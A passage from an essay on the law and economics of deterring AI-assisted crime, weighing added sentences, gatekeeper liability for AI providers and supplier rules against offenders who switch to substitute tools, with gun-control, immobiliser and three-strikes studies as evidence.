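The state has few ways to stop a first offence. Police can watch a known fraudster, and a court can restrict a convicted hacker's computer use, but neither has any reason to look at someone with a clean record. Checking customers' criminal histories would have let the Las Vegas bomber through. A safeguard inside the model applies to every user, including him, but it also burdens everyone else.

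Newcomers are also more likely to lack alternatives. An experienced criminal may know a seller, or a forum where others explain which model to use. A pupil who found an app in an app store may not know where else to look once it is removed, and may lose interest before he finds out. The rare newcomer with unusual skill or patience is more likely to find an alternative, and so is harder to stop.

No one can yet reliably estimate the share of AI-enabled harm that first offenders cause. AI companies can see accounts and messages but not convictions. Police and courts hold criminal histories, but their statistics rarely record whether an offender used AI, and many countries keep children's records confidential. Even a clean record may only mean that nobody caught the person earlier. The most useful study would take everyone convicted of a given offence over several years and compare the previous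 convictions of those who used AI with those of the rest. For sexual deepfakes, it would also need an anonymous survey, because most people who make them probably never come into contact with the police.

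## What an added penalty does to someone already committing a crime

A scammer who uses a chatbot already risks prison for the scam. Several legislatures have added or are considering extra punishment for using AI in a crime. According to the futility argument, this will change little, because someone who has accepted the first risk will accept a slightly bigger one.

Additional deterrence and marginal deterrence are easy to confuse, partly because economists use "marginal" to mean "additional". Additional deterrence is the fall in offending caused by the threat of one more rule or penalty. For example, some fraudsters might quit because a state adds two years to the sentence for AI-assisted fraud. Marginal deterrence is the effect of graded penalties in steering people who will commit some crime anyway toward a less serious one. A kidnapper who expects ten years for kidnapping and life for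 murder has a reason to leave the victim alive. A new penalty can strengthen additional deterrence while weakening marginal deterrence.

### The expected penalty

Economists usually model an offender as someone weighing up a gamble. In the basic version that Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, set out, a person commits a crime if the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment (p) multiplied by its size (s):

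expected penalty = p × s

Suppose, with invented figures, that a year of fraud carries a 2% chance of a five-year prison sentence. The fraudster's expected penalty is 2% of five years, or about 37 days. If the legislature then adds two years for using AI, the expected penalty rises by 2% of two years, or about 15 days.

Whether 15 days is enough depends on how much more he earns with AI. Say he makes $50,000 a year without it and $60,000 with it. The new penalty will deter him from using AI only if he would pay more than about $685 to avoid each expected day in prison, which is five times what he earns in a day without AI. Some people would pay that. But he can avoid the added penalty by committing fraud without AI, so even a law that stops him from using it might leave his victims with most of their losses.

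The 15 days is probably an overestimate. Prosecutors have to prove that he used AI, and if they prove it in half of cases, the figure falls to about seven days. He would also serve the extra two years last, after the five he was already risking. Polinsky and Shavell note that people give less weight to distant years, and that the first years in prison may hurt the most because of brutal treatment and the stigma of having been there at all.

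The fraudster also has to know about the law. He responds to the penalty he believes he faces, which may be far from the real one. Some offenders look up the penalty, as the operators in Myanmar did, but changing the law does not influence those who never check.

An added penalty would weigh more heavily on a pupil who circulates a fake nude picture of a classmate than on a scammer abroad. The pupil is easier to catch, though the penalty would matter to him only if he thought about it at all.

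### Hanged for a sheep

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker drew out an awkward implication of the formula. A 25% chance of a $4,000 fine and a 10% chance of a $10,000 fine both have an expected cost of $1,000. If offenders care only about the expected cost, the two deter equally well, but the second needs fewer police. A state could keep saving money by raising fines and cutting enforcement until fines could go no higher.

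This makes sense if an offender can choose only whether to commit one particular crime. It works badly if he can also choose how serious a crime to commit, because a state that gives everyone the maximum penalty can't threaten the worst offenders with anything more. George Stigler, another economist, made this objection in 1970 and apparently coined the term "marginal deterrence". The Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria and the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham had already argued in the eighteenth century that penalties should rise with the harm done, so that people who were going to offend anyway would have a reason to do less damage.

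According to an English proverb, one might as well be hanged for a sheep as for a lamb. If the penalty for stealing either animal is death, a thief who has decided to steal will take the more valuable one. Friedman and Sjostrom's *Hanged for a Sheep* (1993) and Steven Shavell's 1992 paper are among the economics papers that model this idea formally. In models of this kind, the police detect all crimes at the same rate, so the state can make the worse crime riskier only by punishing it more severely. In reality, the state can also assign more detectives to the worse crime. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of police who devote more resources to catching kidnappers who have killed.

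To make penalties rise steeply with the seriousness of the crime, a legislature may have to keep the penalty for the lesser crime so low that more people commit it. The theory doesn't always favour grading penalties this way, either. Wilde (1992), in *Criminal Choice, Nonmonetary Sanctions, and Marginal Deterrence*, found that the most general version of the model did not imply that more harmful acts should receive greater penalties. Reaching that conclusion required special assumptions, which Wilde says readers may or may not find reasonable.

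The effect of a flat penalty for using AI depends a lot on what a legislator means by "flat". The table compares two versions, again using hypothetical criminal sentences. The lesser fraud might be a fake invoice for a few hundred dollars, and the worse one might be using a cloned voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings.

| | No AI penalty | Two years added for any use of AI | Ten years for any fraud with AI |
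|---|---|---|---|
| Lesser fraud | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
| Worse fraud | 6 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| Extra prison for choosing the worse fraud | 5 years | 5 years | none |

The ten-year rule has the same problem as hanging thieves whether they steal a sheep or a lamb. Someone who has already used AI for the invoice faces no greater penalty for moving on to the pensioner. The two-year addition does less damage because it keeps the five-year gap between the sentences for the two crimes.

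The two-year addition still removes one reason for restraint. It is the same for every use of AI, so a fraudster who asks a chatbot to correct his spelling incurs it in full. Cloning a voice or running a thousand conversations at once then adds nothing to the AI part of his sentence. To discourage the more dangerous uses, a legislature would have to punish them more than the trivial ones.

### Evidence on graded penalties

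California had a rule similar to the ten-year rule, on a much larger scale. Under its three-strikes law of 1994, a conviction for any of the listed "triggering" offences, which ranged from burglary to murder, made every later felony count as a strike. A second strike doubled the sentence, and a third brought 25 years to life, or three times the normal sentence if that was longer. People facing a third strike generally risked no more for a violent felony than for a non-violent one.

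Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, measured this law's effects using the fact that the order of a person's offences can change how many strikes he has. Suppose two men have each committed one theft and one burglary. Burglary is a triggering offence and theft is not. The man who stole first has one strike, so his next felony will be his second strike. The man who burgled first has two, so his next felony could bring a life sentence. Their records are otherwise the same. Iyengar used the records of people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999 to measure how the gap between such offenders changed when the law came in.

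Iyengar found both kinds of deterrence. Participation in crime fell by 20% among people facing a second strike and by 28% among those facing a third. But among the third-strike group, the probability that a new crime was violent rose by 9 percentage points. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 crimes by this group were violent before the law. Afterwards there would be 72 crimes, about 21 of them violent, so the entire reduction would be in nonviolent crimes such as theft. Iyengar also found that some repeat offenders took their crimes to neighbouring states with milder laws.

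The finding about violence is less secure than the finding that crime fell. Iyengar's data left out juvenile convictions and convictions in other states, both of which could count as strikes. Iyengar reports that Marvell and Moody found more murders in states with three-strikes laws, which fits the finding about violence. But Iyengar also reports that Helland and Tabarrok found the deterrent effect concentrated among violent offenders, which doesn't fit easily. Two extra years for using AI would presumably produce much less of either effect than 25 years to life did.

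*Marginal deterrence at work* (Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo, 2019) is a larger study, but it measures how sentences vary across crimes and states, not how an added penalty affects someone already committing a crime. It used a 2004 survey to examine the sentences of 8,071 inmates in American prisons. Sentences rose steeply with the seriousness of the crime, and the average for first-degree murder was 30 times the average for attempted trespass against property. For the same type of crime, sentences were about 19% longer in states with the death penalty. The theory predicts this, because a higher maximum gives a state more room to space out the penalties below it. Sentences were also longer where police wages, used as a measure of the cost of catching criminals, were lower.

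This evidence suggests that legislators and judges behave roughly as the theory recommends, but it doesn't test whether criminals respond. Crinò and colleagues acknowledge that ancient Roman and Hebrew law also punished worse crimes more harshly, and that a state might do so for moral reasons or to keep dangerous people locked up. They also show that states with high crime rates in the late 1990s later became harsher on the worst crimes and more lenient on the least serious ones, and that violent crime then fell faster there than elsewhere. Marginal deterrence would produce that pattern, but so would many other things that happened in those states at the time.

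### Extra years for using a gun

The nearest precedent for an AI penalty is the American "add-on" gun law, which lengthens the sentence of anyone who has a gun while committing a felony. Thirty states had adopted such laws by 1996. Like an AI penalty, an add-on punishes someone already committing a crime for their choice of tool.

These laws also let researchers separate deterrence from incapacitation, which means preventing crime by keeping offenders locked up. Abrams (2011), in *Estimating the Deterrent Effect of Incarceration using Sentencing Enhancements*, gives the example of a state where robbery carries five years in prison and a new law adds three if the robber uses a gun. A robber convicted just after the law changes would have spent the next five years in prison anyway. If gun robberies fall during that time, the threat of a longer sentence must have deterred people, because robbers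 sentenced under the new law haven't started serving the extra three years.

Abrams compared states that passed their laws on different dates and found that gun robberies fell by about 5% within three years. Gun assaults did not change significantly, perhaps because people often commit them in anger, though the data on assaults were also poorer. Robberies without guns and burglaries also fell, so Abrams concludes that some robbers gave up crime altogether instead of changing weapons. Something else may have been reducing crime in those states, which would make the 5% too high, but the result for gun robberies held up under many alternative tests.

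Other studies of added sentences differ on the size of the effect. Kessler and Levitt's *Using Sentence Enhancements to Distinguish between Deterrence and Incapacitation* (1999) applied the same logic to California's Proposition 8, which lengthened sentences for selected crimes. In the following year, those crimes fell by more than 10% relative to similar crimes that the law didn't cover. Marvell and Moody, who studied the same gun laws as Abrams with different methods, found little effect. Raphael and Ludwig found no effect from Project Exile, a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that sent felons caught with guns to federal courts for much longer sentences.

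Criminologists tend to be more sceptical than economists about these laws. One reason is that the added penalty may not lengthen a robber's total sentence by as much as the law suggests. The Marshall Project's *Politicians Still Say Longer Prison Sentences Prevent Gun Violence* (2015) cites the law professor Michael Tonry, who pointed out that judges who must add years for a gun often take some off the sentence for the robbery. If a judge cuts a five-year robbery sentence to three before adding the compulsory three, the robber serves six years instead of eight.

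A 5% fall would still be worth having if it took little to achieve, but there are reasons to expect a smaller one from an AI penalty. The victim of a gun robbery has usually seen the gun and can describe it in court, whereas the victim of a romance scam doesn't know whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages. A robber also works face to face, in a city with its own police force, while the Poipet scammers worked from another country.

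### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling either the chance of punishment or its severity doubles the expected penalty. Most of the evidence suggests that offenders don't treat the two as interchangeable.

In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews this research and concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. He singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing, including one of Project Exile. Two others looked at young people reaching the age when adult courts take over and penalties jump. In Florida, Lee and McCrary found no clear drop in offending at 18. Hjalmarsson found that young men at that age raised their estimate of the chance of jail for stealing a car by about 5 percentage points, but she found no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

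In the fourth study, on three-strikes sentencing, Helland and Tabarrok compared people with two strikes to people tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offense. Those with two strikes had about 20% fewer arrests. But the researchers estimated that imprisoning people for 25 years or more probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

In the fifth study, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial of ways to make people pay overdue court fines. They found that an imminent threat of jail was a powerful incentive to pay, even when the stay would be short, and called this effect "the miracle of the cells". The penalty was mild compared with three strikes, but anyone who didn't pay was very likely to suffer it.

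Nagin argues that each extra year in prison deters less than the one before. The threat of one year instead of none may deter a lot, but raising a sentence from 20 years to 22 adds little, possibly nothing. Much of what an offender suffers for a crime also comes as soon as the police arrest him, when his family finds out and his employer sacks him, and a longer sentence doesn't add to that. According to the National Institute of Justice's summary of Nagin's work, even very harsh punishment doesn't deter criminals effectively when they see only a slim chance of getting caught.

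For the fraudster with a 2% chance of serving five years, raising the chance to 4% would add 37 expected days in prison, compared with 15 for the AI penalty. If Nagin is right, the real gap in deterrence is wider than the gap in expected days. But catching twice as many fraudsters is expensive, particularly when they are abroad, whereas a legislature can add two years by amending one line of a statute.

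According to the futility argument, one more prohibition won't deter criminals. This is roughly right about professional fraudsters beyond the reach of the police, if the prohibition only adds a longer sentence. It is less accurate about offenders the police can easily find. The argument also covers only the fear of punishment, so it doesn't address whether denial, which makes the means of crime harder to get, would affect the same people.

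### Sentence increases for AI-assisted crime

The best-known American proposal is the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced on 25 November 2025. The bill would set special maximum penalties for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud, money laundering and the impersonation of federal officials when the offender had "the assistance of artificial intelligence". Its findings describe how someone used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice in calls to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress in July 2025.

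For most defendants, the bill would not raise the longest prison sentence a court could impose. It sets a maximum of 20 years for AI-assisted mail fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, 30 years for bank fraud and three years for impersonating an official, and federal law already allows the same maximums when these crimes are committed without AI. The bill would therefore add nothing to the expected prison term for them, compared with the 15 days added in the invented example. *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025), a news article republished by Lieu's office, overstates the effect on prison when it says the bill would raise the maximum for both fines and prison terms.

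The maximum fine would rise to $1 million for AI-assisted wire fraud and $2 million for AI-assisted bank fraud. With a 2% chance of punishment, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $20,000, which would matter to someone who makes $60,000 a year. But a court can't collect money that a fraudster doesn't have. If he has $30,000 that the authorities can find, his expected loss from the fine is at most 2% of that, or $600.

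The bill does little harm to marginal deterrence, because a maximum sentence leaves the judge free to give a shorter one for a lesser fraud. But it sets no threshold for "assistance", so it would cover a fraudster who used AI to translate one email as well as one who cloned a minister's voice. congress.wiki's *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* warns that this could lead to inconsistent prosecutions, and that investigators would have extra work proving that AI was involved.

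The same page shows no progress on the bill after the day it was introduced, and the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. An earlier version from November 2024 lapsed the same way, and AGORA's *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* lists it as defunct.

Utah's *S.B. 131*, in force since July 2024, lets a judge or the parole board count the use of AI against an offender who used it knowingly and received "material assistance" from it, which the law defines as significant or essential support. Under the original bill, any use of AI in certain offences, including fraud and identity abuse, would have raised the crime by one grade, so that a class C misdemeanour became a class B. The final version covers more crimes but leaves the decision to the judge, who can disregard minor uses such as correcting a spelling mistake.

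In Peru, the Congreso de la República's *Ley 32314* (2025) added the use of AI to several parts of the criminal code in April 2025. The law firm Osterling's *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial será agravante en la comisión de delitos* (2025) explains that fraud is now aggravated if the offender used AI to manipulate somebody's voice, image or movements in order to cause the victim a financial loss. Using AI also aggravates several copyright offences, including plagiarism.

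Italy's AI law, in force since October 2025, lets courts increase sentences for crimes in general when AI was an "insidious means" of committing the crime or made its consequences worse, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The law created a separate offence, with one to five years in prison, for causing unjust harm by spreading deceptive deepfakes of someone without their consent.

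It is too early to know whether any of these laws has reduced crime. A study like Abrams's would need separate figures for AI-assisted and ordinary fraud from before and after each law changed, and police statistics rarely provide them.

Congress has also considered a bill closer to Nagin's advice. In September 2026 the House passed the GUARD Act, which would let local police spend existing federal grants on investigating financial scams, including by hiring analysts and buying software to trace stolen cryptocurrency. Reddick (2026) explains in *House passes bill to equip local law enforcement with scam-fighting tools* that victims often complain their case is too small for federal investigators and too technical for local police. The bill would not lengthen anyone's sentence, but it could raise the chance of punishment for people who help with scams from inside the United States, such as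 those who move the money, though probably not for scammers in Poipet.

### Plea bargains, incapacitation and condemnation

Supporters of tougher sentences can accept most of this evidence and still want the penalties, because a sentence does other things besides deter.

An added penalty gives prosecutors something to bargain with. Most criminal convictions happen without a trial, because the defendant pleads guilty to a reduced charge. A prosecutor who can threaten two more years for using AI can offer to drop them in return for a plea, or for evidence against the people running the scam. In the second case, the threat of a harsher sentence for one offender raises the chance of catching others, which is what Nagin favours in his review. The threat may also lead innocent defendants to plead guilty to avoid the risk of a longer sentence.

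But harsher penalties don't always produce more pleas. Iyengar reports that the fraction of cases decided by a jury rose by almost 10% after California passed its three-strikes law. Iyengar couldn't prove that the law was responsible, but lawyers and judges thought it was a main cause. Defendants who faced a very long sentence even after a plea had little to lose by going to trial. An AI penalty would be more useful in plea bargaining if it were modest and the prosecutor could drop it.

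Incapacitation works even on offenders who don't know about the penalty or fear it, because a fraudster in prison generally can't defraud the public. But adding two years to a five-year sentence prevents nothing until the sixth year, when he is older and perhaps less likely to offend. Those two years would cost about $73,000, at the roughly $100 a day that Abrams cites from older American studies. And if he was one of many people typing messages in a scam centre, his employers will have replaced him long before the extra two years begin.

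Incapacitation makes most sense for unusually dangerous people, and AI use is a poor way to identify them. It might have marked out a sophisticated criminal when few people used such tools, but a fraudster who asks a chatbot to tidy up his emails today is doing what many office workers do.

The last defence is that the law should condemn what people find especially cruel. Someone who telephones a mother in her daughter's cloned voice to beg for ransom has arguably done something worse than a fraudster who sends her a fake invoice for the same amount. A legislature can reasonably want the sentence to reflect that, even if the longer sentence never deters anyone. Dunn's reason for sponsoring the American bill was partly of this kind. He said that laws "must keep up" with the technology (*AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials*, 2025).

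Imitating a daughter in danger makes the ransom call worse, and the call would be just as cruel if a gifted mimic made it without AI. A penalty for any use of AI would apply to the man who had AI translate his invoice but not to the mimic. Italy's law comes closer to addressing the added harm, because it considers whether AI made the crime more insidious or its consequences worse.

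## How a rule on suppliers can reach people who ignore the law

Since 1998, European Union law has required carmakers to fit every new car with an engine immobiliser, an electronic device that keeps the engine from starting without the right key. The rule applies to carmakers, but it also keeps thieves from starting the car, even if they have never heard of the rule or would ignore it. *The engine immobiliser*, by Van Ours and Vollaard, estimates that the device cut car theft by 40%, after accounting for thieves who switched to unprotected cars. Carmakers had to fit 34 cars at €50 each to prevent one theft, a total cost of €1,700. An earlier version of the paper, *The engine immobilizer*, used Dutch data from 1995 to 2008 and estimated a 50% fall.

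A rule on suppliers can work by denial, which means reducing crime by making the tools for it harder, more expensive or riskier to get, whether or not the offender fears punishment. Deterrence requires the offender to know about a threat, believe it and care about it, while denial only requires him to run into the obstacle. A scammer who never looks up the penalty for using AI, or who lives where no police force will pursue him, can ignore a longer sentence, but he still loses access when the supplier closes his account. Denial can fail if the supplier also ignores the rule or the offender finds what he needs elsewhere.

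Some rules both make a crime harder to commit and raise the risk of getting caught. In 1980 West Germany introduced fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet. The law was a road safety measure and did not mention theft, but motorcycle thefts fell by more than 60%, according to *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989). Thefts had also fallen in England and the Netherlands after helmet laws there. Mayhew and colleagues presume that the laws hindered people who stole on impulse. Such a thief rarely has a helmet with him, so needing one is an obstacle, and the risk of getting caught may also deter him, because a bareheaded rider soon attracts attention.

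### When the offender cannot pay for the harm

Punishing thieves while leaving carmakers alone is a limited way to reduce car theft. Writing about guns, Cook and Leitzel argue that many offenders can't pay for the harm they do, and that prison is an imperfect replacement for payment. Economists call people who can't pay "judgment-proof", because a court can order them to pay but can't collect the money. Raising the fine to make up for offenders who escape doesn't help with people who couldn't pay the original fine. Many people would also think it unjust to ruin someone for a petty offence just because the police seldom solve that sort of case.

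The alternative is to charge for the risk in advance, as an insurer would. Cook and Leitzel roughly estimate such a premium for American handguns in the mid-1990s. They take 10,000 unjustified killings a year, value each life at $1 million, which they consider low, and divide the total by 60 million handguns to get $167 per gun per year. Allowing for killers who would have used another weapon reduces this to about $100. A careful owner with a clean record ought to pay far less, while a violent young man's premium ought to be more than he could afford. Cook and Leitzel therefore regard the ban on selling guns to felons as a practical way to set felons' premiums higher than any of them could pay.

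Verified access to an AI model follows similar reasoning. A security researcher who passes the check gives up a little time and privacy, while someone who can't pass it can't get access at any price. Insurers and AI companies both sort people crudely. An insurer can set premiums using only a few facts about each customer, and an AI company may know little more about a new user than an email address and a payment card.

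Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, apply the same economics to online platforms. They argue that ideally the law would hold only the wrongdoer liable, because he can prevent the harm at the least expense. Someone about to upload a sexual deepfake can refrain without spending anything, whereas the platform must pay for staff or software to find it. But online wrongdoers are often anonymous, beyond the reach of American law or unable to pay, and in those cases they favour making the platform liable as well.

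Opponents of such liability reply that platforms already have good reason to keep criminals out, since users will leave a service full of fraud. Spier and Van Loo answer that platforms also earn money from bad actors, who see advertisements and may post material that attracts other users. The opponents' reply is more convincing when the victims are customers. A fraudster may use a cloned voice to rob a pensioner who has never used the cloning software and so can't punish the company by cancelling a subscription. Spier and Van Loo consider the case for liability strongest when the victims are bystanders like her.

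### Gatekeepers and the conditions for using them

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the standard analysis of this approach, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asks when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct. A gatekeeper is a supplier or intermediary who can withhold something an offender needs. Kraakman had in mind lawyers and accountants, without whose help a client may be unable to commit fraud.

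Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions for using gatekeeper liability:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters it.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever else the market offers them.
- The law can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

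Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent people, including the friction that policing creates between gatekeepers and their honest clients.

Fraud run from a compound abroad meets the condition about penalties fairly easily. Incentives are less clear-cut. OpenAI closed the Poipet accounts without citing any law that required it to, but a competitor might not do the same. Some crimes are also harder to detect than others. A filter can detect a request to undress the woman in a photograph more easily than it can distinguish a romance scammer's affectionate message from the many genuine ones.

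The condition about reliable prevention is the hardest to meet, because a company can close a scammer's account but can't stop him from opening one with a competitor. Applying the condition strictly seems too demanding, since it would rule out gatekeeper liability wherever offenders have any alternative. A rule that stops half the offenders may be worth having if its burdens are small, so legislators need to know how many offenders will switch companies and how much harm they will do afterwards.

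Kraakman distinguished several roles for gatekeepers. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, a chaperone watches over a client during a long relationship, and a whistleblower alerts the authorities. A company that hosts an AI model can play all these roles by refusing accounts, monitoring conversations and reporting what it finds. An app store can act as a bouncer toward nudification apps, but it sees little of what people do with an app after installing it.

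Badly designed liability can make gatekeepers less watchful. Zittrain describes two American defamation cases about early online services. In 1991 a court excused CompuServe for a newsletter on its system, in the mistaken belief that the company had no way to screen what people uploaded. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as a publisher, with much heavier responsibility for its users' posts, because it did screen them. The second court acknowledged that Prodigy might prefer to become more passive as a result. An AI law that penalised companies only for misuse they had looked for would give them the same incentive to stop looking.

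Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, creates the opposite problem. Zittrain cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani, who argued that it would make online gatekeepers too cautious. A provider that has to pay for every fraud it misses, but loses only a small subscription fee when it turns away an honest customer, will turn away many honest customers.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) is more sceptical. It argues that gatekeeper liability makes sense only if adding it to the liability of individuals and firms deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which depends on numerous complex conditions. Legislators who are wary of new burdens may never be convinced. But the criticism concerns corporate wrongdoing, where the wrongdoer is often a company with a registered address and money in the bank. It is weaker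 for anonymous scammers, because direct liability does so little to deter them.

Sometimes no gatekeeper is left for a rule to target. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, which distributed a program for sharing files directly between users' computers. According to Zittrain, the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software, because the newest versions no longer depended on a central service that a court could shut down. He expected regulators to ask programmers to write software that they could recall or alter after people had installed it. Downloadable AI models raise the same difficulty, because they can also run without a central service.

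### Does crime move elsewhere?

Criminologists have studied obstacles to crime for decades, mostly in the physical world. Ronald Clarke, who co-wrote the helmet study, helped develop situational crime prevention, which tries to change the circumstances in which people offend rather than the people themselves. The first group of techniques in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* increases the effort a crime takes, through measures such as immobilisers, anti-robbery screens, tamper-proof packaging and entry phones.

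The usual objection is that blocked offenders will commit the same crime elsewhere or a different crime instead, which criminologists call displacement. Clarke explains that the objection holds if opportunity only determines when and where crimes happen, but if opportunity is a cause of crime, removing it should prevent some crimes altogether. His early work left open whether opportunity is a cause, but by Felson and Clarke's *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (1998), he was prepared to say that it is.

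The most cited evidence is Guerette and Bowers's 2009 review, *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, which covers 102 evaluations of situational measures containing 574 separate checks for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks, and its opposite, diffusion of benefits, where crime also fell among targets that the measure didn't protect, appeared in 27%. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, suggest that offenders are unsure how far a new risk extends and overestimate how unrewarding certain crimes have become. A thief who has heard that cars now have immobilisers might leave an old car alone without checking whether it has one.

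The 26% is the share of checks that showed any sign of displacement, not the share of crimes that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes the figures as a general guide, because the reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement. The Center adds that where displacement did occur, it tended to be smaller than the reduction in crime. Researchers can also miss displacement, because local police figures will include a burglar who moves to the next street but probably not one who takes up card fraud.

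These studies are good evidence that displacement isn't inevitable, but they don't provide a rate that applies to AI, because a burglar has to learn a new neighbourhood, while a scammer refused by one chatbot can quickly try another.

Car theft shows that the effect of a security measure depends on what else thieves can steal. Nick Morgan and three colleagues at Britain's Home Office compared countries where immobilisers spread at different speeds. According to Webster's summary, the devices had little effect at first because thieves switched to older cars without them, but theft fell sharply once most cars had one. *Aging Vehicles*, a study of British thefts, also found that some theft shifted to other vehicles, but total theft still fell. In West Germany, thefts of cars and bicycles did not rise after the helmet fines. A bicycle is a poor replacement for a motorcycle, and a car is probably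 harder to steal, so motorcycle thieves may have had no convenient alternative.

### From the lawful market to the illicit one

A rule on lawful suppliers may still affect an offender who buys from an illicit one, which is why Cook and Leitzel reject the futility syllogism. A tax on new guns sends some lawful buyers to the second-hand market that criminals rely on, which raises prices there at once. Over the following years, people buy fewer new guns, so fewer reach that market and prices rise again.

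Higher gun prices affect crime because they lead offenders to economise. A young robber with little money might sell a gun sooner when he needs cash, take longer to buy another, or leave it at home so that the police can't confiscate it. He is then armed for less of his criminal career, even though he has never bought from a gun shop. A major drug dealer can afford the higher price and will probably carry on as before.

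Taxes on guns and bans on a particular type of gun raise prices in the illicit market even if nobody polices it, because they make the guns scarcer or more expensive to supply. A ban on sales to felons, by contrast, leaves plenty of guns in private hands, and a private seller has no reason to charge a felon more than anyone else unless selling to a felon is risky. Cook and Leitzel therefore expect such a ban to have little effect on the illicit prices felons pay unless the state also pursues illicit sellers. The same is true of waiting periods.

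Verified access resembles the ban on gun sales to felons, because it restricts who can buy the product without changing the product itself. If a verified customer can rent out his login without risk, a fraudster may pay little more than the ordinary subscription price. The provider can make renting more expensive by looking for shared logins and closing the accounts. A safeguard that applies to every customer is closer to a ban on a type of gun, since nobody has an unrestricted account to rent out, but it also takes the capability away from honest customers.

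Cook and Leitzel want police to force illicit gun dealers into secrecy, so that buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other. That raises transaction costs, meaning the effort, delay and risk of obtaining something, apart from its price. These obstacles matter particularly for software, which people can copy for free. A fraudster may find a free model and still spend days getting it to run, or pay for a criminal chatbot that turns out to be a scam.

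### A model of substitution

A simple model shows how these pieces fit together. Suppose a free tool becomes unavailable to offenders through lawful channels. Let v be what the tool was worth to a particular offender and c the full cost of the illicit route, including transaction costs. Let q be the quality of the substitute, where 1 means as good as the original. He switches if

q × v > c

If getting an illicit tool takes $700 worth of money, time and risk, and the tool is 70% as good as the original, switching is worthwhile only for people who valued the original at more than $1,000. A pupil who valued a nudification app at $20 would give up, while a scam centre that earned $50,000 with its chatbot would switch. If 60% of offenders fall below the $1,000 threshold, they give up and the other 40% switch.

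To get from offenders to harm, assume that those who give up do no further harm, and that the harm done by those who switch shrinks in proportion to the quality of their tool. If s is the share of the original harm that the switchers caused, then

fall in harm = 1 − (s × q)

If harm was spread evenly, the 40% who switch caused 40% of it. They now do 70% as much, which leaves 28% of the original harm, a fall of 72%. But if they caused 90% of the harm, 63% of it remains, a fall of only 37%.

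In the second case, the 60% who give up account for just 10 of the 37 percentage points. The other 27 come from giving determined offenders a worse tool. When a few offenders cause most of the harm, the quality of the tool they switch to matters more than the number of people who quit. A company that reports driving away most of its abusive users has therefore revealed little about how much harm it prevented.

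The illicit route differs in each row of the table. In the first three rows, the costs keep the cutoff at $1,000, so the same 40% switch. When the substitute is free, everyone switches.

| Illicit route | Fall in harm if harm is spread evenly | Fall in harm if the determined 40% cause nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Costs $700, 70% as good | 72% | 37% |
| Costs $950, 95% as good | 62% | 14.5% |
| Costs $1,000, equally good | 60% | 10% |
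| Free, 70% as good | 30% | 30% |
| Free, 95% as good | 5% | 5% |
| Free, equally good | 0% | 0% |

How much a rule on suppliers reduces harm depends on how determined offenders are, how good the substitute is, and how concentrated the harm is among those who switch. If the substitute takes no money or effort to get, even the least determined offenders switch, so determination and concentration no longer matter. Harm then falls only to the extent that the substitute is worse than the original.

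The futility argument is therefore right when a near-perfect substitute is free. It is also nearly right when the substitute costs something but almost all the harm comes from people who will pay for it. If the substitute is 95% as good and the people who switch to it caused 99% of the harm, harm falls by about 6%. The existence of a substitute isn't enough to make the argument right, even if the worst offenders will find it.

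The model's assumptions can bias its results in either direction. Someone who stops using the tool may still commit the crime; a romance scammer without a chatbot, for example, can write his own messages. If people who stop using the tool still do half as much harm as before, the 72% falls to 42% and the 37% to 32%.

Harm may not shrink in proportion to quality. A model 70% as good might translate a scammer's messages well enough that switching to it wouldn't reduce the harm he does, and the 37% would become 10%. The same model might be useless for finding a difficult flaw in a bank's software, in which case that harm would disappear.

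Switching can increase harm. A scammer who moves from a hosted model to one on his own computer no longer has a provider watching him, closing his accounts or passing evidence to the police. If harm was spread evenly among users, the switchers would have to do two and a half times as much harm as before to cancel out the benefit. If they already caused nine-tenths of the harm, an increase of about 11% would be enough.

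All these figures also change over time. As old cars without immobilisers wore out, thieves had fewer alternatives and the rule on carmakers became more effective. Free AI models improve from year to year, which moves a restriction towards the bottom of the table unless the restricted models improve as fast.

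## What firearm controls do to criminals' supply

Whether an offender switches to an illicit supplier depends on how expensive, difficult or risky the switch is, and guns are among the best-studied examples. U.S. federal law puts many of its duties on licensed dealers. They may not sell to felons or minors, and since 1994 they have had to run a background check on each buyer. A private owner who occasionally sells a gun generally doesn't have to run one unless state law requires it.

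### Where armed offenders got their guns

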